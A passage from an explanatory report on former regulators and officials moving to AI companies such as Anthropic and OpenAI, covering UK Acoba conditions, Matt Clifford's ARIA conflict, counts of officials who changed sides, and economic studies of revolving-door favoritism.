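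Lowe faced no lobbying ban, which makes sense for an engineer. Neither Lowe nor McGregor had the power to investigate or fine Anthropic, so they are not former regulators. But McGregor had recent knowledge of the government's international AI policy and joined a company with a direct interest in it.

### Booth-Smith and the Acoba letter

Public records contain far more about people who worked close to the prime minister. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, advises Microsoft and Anthropic, according to City AM's *Why Westminster's finest keep ending up on Big Tech's payroll*. George Osborne joined OpenAI in December 2025 to work with governments on AI infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025). Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, applied for an advertised job in external affairs at Anthropic. Because of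 his rank, Acoba considered his case and published its reasoning in a full letter.

In its letter, Acoba considered one contact between Booth-Smith and AI companies, a May 2023 meeting where Sunak and the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic discussed the safe development of AI. Booth-Smith told Acoba that he attended as an observer, did not speak and had no other dealings with Anthropic while in office. The Cabinet Office confirmed the contact and said he had taken no part in decisions specific to Anthropic. Acoba concluded that there was little risk of the job looking like a reward.

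Acoba was more concerned about Sunak's knowledge and contacts. AI had been a priority for his government, so he had probably seen sensitive information. But Acoba noted that he had been out of office for more than eleven months, that a new government had changed direction, and that DSIT, not Downing Street, was responsible for AI policy and regulation. The Cabinet Office was also concerned that he might use his contacts and his understanding of government contracts to win business for Anthropic.

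Acoba told him not to use privileged information from his time in government. For two years after leaving office, he also could not:

- lobby the UK government for Anthropic or use his government contacts to help it;
- advise it on bids for, or contracts with, the UK government;
- advise it on policies he had been specifically involved in or responsible for at Downing Street;
- lobby people he had met through his government work, in other governments and organizations, to win business for it;
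- have any dealings with the UK government on its behalf.

The letter's last condition did not apply to contact that the government initiated. Anthropic agreed to comply and said that other senior staff would do any lobbying. Its external affairs team in London already included McGregor, whose three months without government contact ended that same May.

Booth-Smith got much stricter conditions than McGregor, even though McGregor had worked directly on AI policy and left government far more recently. Booth-Smith's rank explains some of the difference, since the most senior officials normally face a two-year lobbying ban. The difference is still odd if the conditions are meant to protect current policy knowledge. Booth-Smith's time-limited conditions ran out in about mid-2026, so Acoba's ban on advising Anthropic about his old policies no longer applies. The House of Lords code of conduct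 still bars him from paid lobbying as a member.

### Clifford's five days in two jobs

Matt Clifford became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs at the start of September 2026, in charge of its work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack. He still chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, and planned to keep that job. He had earlier written the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the UK government's strategy for expanding the use of AI, and helped set up the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, Britain's counterpart to CAISI. He stopped advising the prime minister on AI in 2025.

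ARIA also had a commercial license for Anthropic's technology. An ARIA spokesperson said the business ministry had reviewed the overlap and agreed safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. But Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" and wrote to the government to ask how it had come about.

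Anthropic replied that Clifford would recuse himself from any ARIA matter involving the company. It also argued that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on purchases and on spending within programs (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). Anthropic said Clifford could not see the commercial discussions between the two organizations.

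That answers the worry that Clifford might steer ARIA's money to Anthropic, but a recusal limited to Anthropic's own dealings with ARIA would not stop him from seeing the plans of companies Anthropic might want to buy. Tom Darling, who runs a campaign group critical of American technology companies' influence in Britain, pointed out in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI Strategy* that ARIA's chair has access to confidential information about such British firms, and that Anthropic had bought at least four startups in 2026. There is no evidence that Clifford misused any such information.

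Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA on September 7, five days after joining Anthropic, writing that he did not want the new job to distract from the agency's work. *The Guardian* reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but he told Darling that nobody had asked him to resign. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reports that he agreed to stay until November 6 while the government looked for a successor, at the request of Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary. Until then, the government again relied on safeguards to manage the conflict of interest.

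Onwurah welcomed the resignation but still wanted to see the conflict-of-interest assessments behind the original approval. It is unclear whether the government has given them to her committee.

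## How common are these moves, and do they change policy?

No watchdog group appears to have counted former regulators at AI companies. Published counts cover wider categories, such as senior officials from one administration or all of a company's lobbyists, so they give only a rough idea of how common these moves are.

### Over 100 Biden officials

On August 3, 2026, the Revolving Door Project published the most recent large count, a tracker of senior Biden officials who went to the AI industry. It started with 98 names and passed 100 within a week. The project reported on August 12 that OpenAI had hired 22 of these people, Anthropic 14 and Meta nine.

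The group's researchers ran targeted searches for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and now worked for AI companies or sat on their boards. They judged seniority from job titles and the scope of the work. Such searches miss people without public profiles, so the total is a minimum under the group's own definition.

That definition is broad. The Revolving Door Project includes chipmakers, defense contractors, lobby groups, startups, investment firms with large AI holdings and consultancies with AI clients. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together account for 45 people, less than half the total.

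Few of those 45 seem to be former regulators. All nine at Meta came from the State Department or the White House. Many of the people the group names at OpenAI and Anthropic worked on national security. Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer, who used to work at the Department of Homeland Security, leads Anthropic's work for civilian federal agencies. Such moves raise questions about government contracts more than about enforcement.

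The tracker also lacks a figure for how many senior Biden officials went to banks, universities or law firms instead, and without it nobody can tell whether AI companies hired an unusual share of them. Almost all political appointees lose their jobs when the presidency changes parties, and in January 2025 this happened while AI companies were expanding quickly. The tracker covers only one administration, but Meta and OpenAI have hired former Trump advisers too, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

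### Other counts and their definitions

An older count shows how much the total depends on what qualifies as a move. *Google's US Revolving Door*, published in April 2016 by the Google Transparency Project, part of the watchdog now called the Tech Transparency Project, found 258 moves by 251 people during Barack Obama's presidency. It counts moves in both directions and includes election campaigns, Congress and Google's outside law firms. For example, it lists Julie Brill because she left the FTC for a law firm that had represented Google.

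The same list includes regulators who went to Google itself. Robert Mahini, an FTC attorney, became its senior policy counsel in late 2012, while the FTC was investigating the company for antitrust violations. Austin Schlick left the FCC the same year to run Google's communications law team. Google was hiring from both agencies long before chatbots became a policy issue.

In September 2022, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl looked at everyone who held, or had held, a European Parliament pass for Google or Meta. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The revolving door* (2022) reports that 79 percent of Google's lobbyists and 71 percent of Meta's had worked for an EU or national public body. These percentages include people who had worked there for as little as two months, even as interns. Only 13 people had moved from a public body to one of the companies within two years.

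It is also normal for a high percentage of lobbyists to have worked in government. In the United States, OpenSecrets found that 53 percent of 2025 lobbyists in a sector that includes Microsoft and Oracle had government experience. Corporate Europe Observatory reports higher figures, but it uses a looser definition.

*A Whopping 75% of FTC Officials Have Revolving Door Conflicts*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that 31 of 41 top FTC officials had such conflicts with at least one industry. The share with technology conflicts was 63 percent, according to the group's article in InsideSources. Unlike the Biden tracker, this count gives conflicts as a share of a known number of officials. But it combines people who had worked for companies before joining the FTC with those who did so afterwards, and it includes lawyers whose firms had technology clients.

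In its reply of May 19, 2026, Ofcom reported a much smaller figure, four senior departures to regulated companies since 2021. This figure is harder to interpret because Ofcom counted only the moves it knew of and did not say how many directors had left in total. Ofcom regulates broadcasters and phone companies as well as online services, so perhaps none of the four went to an AI company.

Mandatory filings would give better numbers. Former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, must tell the agency when they intend to represent a client before it. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, counted 789 such notices over five years, according to Chicago Booth. The FTC's clearance requests used to be a comparable public record.

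None of these counts shows whether hiring a former official changes what a government does. It could, because the official may have friends who still work at the agency, may know how it reaches decisions, or may have gone easy on the company while hoping for a job there.

### Access to former colleagues

Clients pay a lot for personal connections. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell immediately and permanently, by an average of 24 percent. The lobbyists still knew as much about law and procedure, so most of the loss must have come from losing the contact.

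Two further results support this reading. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010) found in an earlier version of *Revolving Door Lobbyists* that the fall was larger when the departing senator was senior or sat on powerful committees. The fall also appeared in a small group of unexpected departures, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010). That makes it less likely that lobbyists were already winding down their business before a planned retirement.

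But the economists measured fees, not whether lobbying changed legislation. A client may pay for a meeting that changes nothing. About three-quarters of the revenue also remained after the senator left office.

The finding applies best to AI companies' lobbyists and policy staff, and it implies that their contacts lose value when an administration changes. It applies less to someone like Elizabeth Kelly, who runs a program for nonprofits.

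Contacts in the party out of power can even be a liability. Anthropic hired several former Biden staffers in early 2025, which "aggravated" Trump officials working on AI, two people familiar with the situation told The Information. In June the company was close to hiring a Republican as its top government relations official, but it called off the hire and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration.

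It is hard to tell how much those hires reduced Anthropic's access, because the company had other disputes with the administration. It opposed a proposed ban on state AI laws. It also fought the Pentagon over acceptable military uses of its models while Trump officials called it "woke", according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

Anthropic kept some access. Its lobbyists met officials from the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). By then its in-house lobbyists included Mary Croghan, a former Republican House aide, and Rachel Appleton, a former Biden Justice Department attorney, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

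### Knowledge of how an agency decides

Inside knowledge is harder to study because advice within a company leaves no public record. Some indirect evidence suggests that employers value this knowledge. Patent law firms, for example, advertise how many of their attorneys used to work at the US Patent and Trademark Office.

AI companies have a legitimate reason to want former regulators. AI law is new and complicated, and a company that misunderstands it may break it by accident. A former enforcer can explain what the agency expects and persuade engineers to take those expectations seriously.

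The same knowledge can also help a company do the minimum. Someone who used to test models for the government can help an employer build better safeguards or prepare a model for the particular tests the government runs, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it had done.

A former congressional staffer described a similar mixture in an interview for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. A cryptocurrency exchange had sent former senior officials who had fought cybercrime to a congressional hearing, where they gave lawmakers useful expertise along with points that suited the company. Congress may well have been better informed as a result, but it had to separate the expertise from the advocacy.

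### Going easy on a future employer

The best evidence of favoritism comes from patent examiners, who decide whether an invention gets a patent. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked over a million patent applications to the examiners who handled them and to the firms, mainly law firms, that later hired some of those examiners.

Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. The patent office assigns applications almost at random within each technical field, so examiners could not simply have picked the easy ones. Later patents also cited these patents 21 to 27 percent less often, a common sign of low quality.

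The economists also looked at other firms in the same ZIP code as the one an examiner later joined, since an examiner who wanted to live in the area might have applied to those firms too. Those firms received 6.2 to 11 percent more grants, and the favoritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Both results fit a hope of employment better than they fit the possibility that an examiner liked a particular firm's work and joined it for that reason. This doesn't require an explicit deal, because an examiner may just avoid annoying people who might later offer a job.

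SEC lawyers behaved differently. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 of them through 284 civil cases over false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent later joined private law firms. If those who left had been currying favor, their cases should have ended more leniently.

Instead, these lawyers won higher damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages. Enforcement was toughest among those who later joined firms specializing in SEC defense. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile of specialization was associated with 28 percent higher damages and a somewhat greater chance of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive. One explanation is that lawyers can show employers their skill through a record of tough enforcement. But enforcement was weaker on some measures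 for lawyers based in Washington and for those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

A major limitation of the SEC study is that it starts when the agency files charges, so it cannot detect cases that a lawyer persuaded colleagues not to bring. It also leaves out senior leaders and rule-making. Michael Smallberg of POGO told The New York Times that he did not dispute the findings but doubted that one study could capture every effect. Five years later, *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) still described the research on departing SEC staff as inconclusive.

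The visibility of the work may help explain why the two studies differ. An SEC lawyer fights public cases against skilled opponents, who can see how good she is. Few people ever look at a patent examiner's many small decisions, and being strict mostly irritates the firm on the other side.

AI regulators do both kinds of work. A competition investigator with a public case against Microsoft is more like the SEC lawyer. An official who privately discusses test results with OpenAI or Anthropic is more like the examiner, and deals with only a handful of possible employers, all of which can pay far more than a government. Favoritism is therefore probably more likely in testing and informal supervision than in litigation.

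But the comparison is loose, because patent examiners have wide personal discretion, whereas AI testers work in teams and CAISI cannot block a release. Also, most of the people who left government in both studies joined law firms, not the companies whose cases they had handled. There are not yet enough AI cases to run a similar test.

### What AI policy experts think

In early 2024 Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, mostly American, about regulatory capture, meaning industry influence that leads to policy against the public interest. Most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured. Experts mentioned companies' power to set the agenda in 15 interviews and advocacy, including private meetings, in 13. The revolving door was not among the six most common answers.

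Some of the experts saw no major problem with these moves. Others expected one once governments had rules to enforce, because the people who wrote the first rules would have rare knowledge and good contacts. One expert compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry. The interviews took place before any general-purpose AI rules were in force, so they help identify what to watch for but are weaker evidence of what has happened since.

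The experts' examples also mostly involved politics. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former French digital minister who joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from parts of the EU AI Act. Another recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had gone to Microsoft. Microsoft later became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum, which suggests access but doesn't show that any law changed as a result.

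Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 articles for 27 ways in which companies influence AI regulation. They found ten cases of the revolving door, of which six were American, three British and one French. The revolving door appeared in 24 percent of a small set of articles that researchers had collected because they concerned regulatory capture, but in only 5 percent of a more systematic sample from Reuters. The Reuters figure is the better guide to how often the news covers the subject. Neither figure measures how often officials move, because reporters favor famous names.

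### Would stricter rules make things worse?

Regulators compete with AI companies for specialists but cannot match their pay. If working for a regulator ruled out a later job in the industry, some good candidates would not apply. deHaan and colleagues expect that an agency that stopped its staff from moving to industry would have to raise salaries or accept weaker applicants. Tabakovic and Wollmann also warn against treating their results as a case for cooling-off periods. The hope of a better job may make examiners work harder even as it biases them, and the researchers cannot tell from their data which effect is larger.

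The FTC used the recruitment argument when it abolished its clearance rule, but some earlier critics of the rule had asked for much less. An article from Brookings, a think tank that discloses donations from Facebook, Google and Amazon, objected that the rule hindered technologists who wanted to work for other organizations with the same goals as the FTC. It did not defend people who switched sides, and a similar article in Lawfare strongly supported restrictions on them. The critics' argument justifies exempting technologists who move to a consumer group or another enforcer, but not abolishing the rule for those who join the company under investigation.

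A more basic weakness of cooling-off periods is that most restrict only access to former colleagues, and a delay of a year or two may not discourage an official who already hopes for a job.

### Moves from industry into government

People who move from industry into government make decisions themselves or advise those who do, while a former official at an AI company can at most influence those decisions from outside. *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reports that the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, as an adviser on industrial AI in June 2026, weeks after Siemens had helped secure a rollback of EU AI rules. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry on September 10, according to *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). In Britain, Doug Gurr, a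 former head of Amazon UK, became the CMA's interim chair in January 2025 and its permanent chair a year later. He recused himself from a case about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, but critics quoted in *Inside ex-Amazon Exec's Appointment to UK Competition Watchdog* (Yan, 2026) worry more about his influence on the agency's priorities. The CMA blocked no mergers in his first year. The government rejects the criticism, and it had removed his predecessor in a push for economic growth, so the change in policy may have led to his appointment rather than resulted from it. In the United States, *Corporate Capture at Commerce* (Everson and Pasternak, 2026), a Public Citizen review of 112 financial disclosures by Trump appointees, found significant conflicts in 30. Most have little to do with AI, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that controls chip exports, had represented Meta among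 more than 50 clients as a lawyer.
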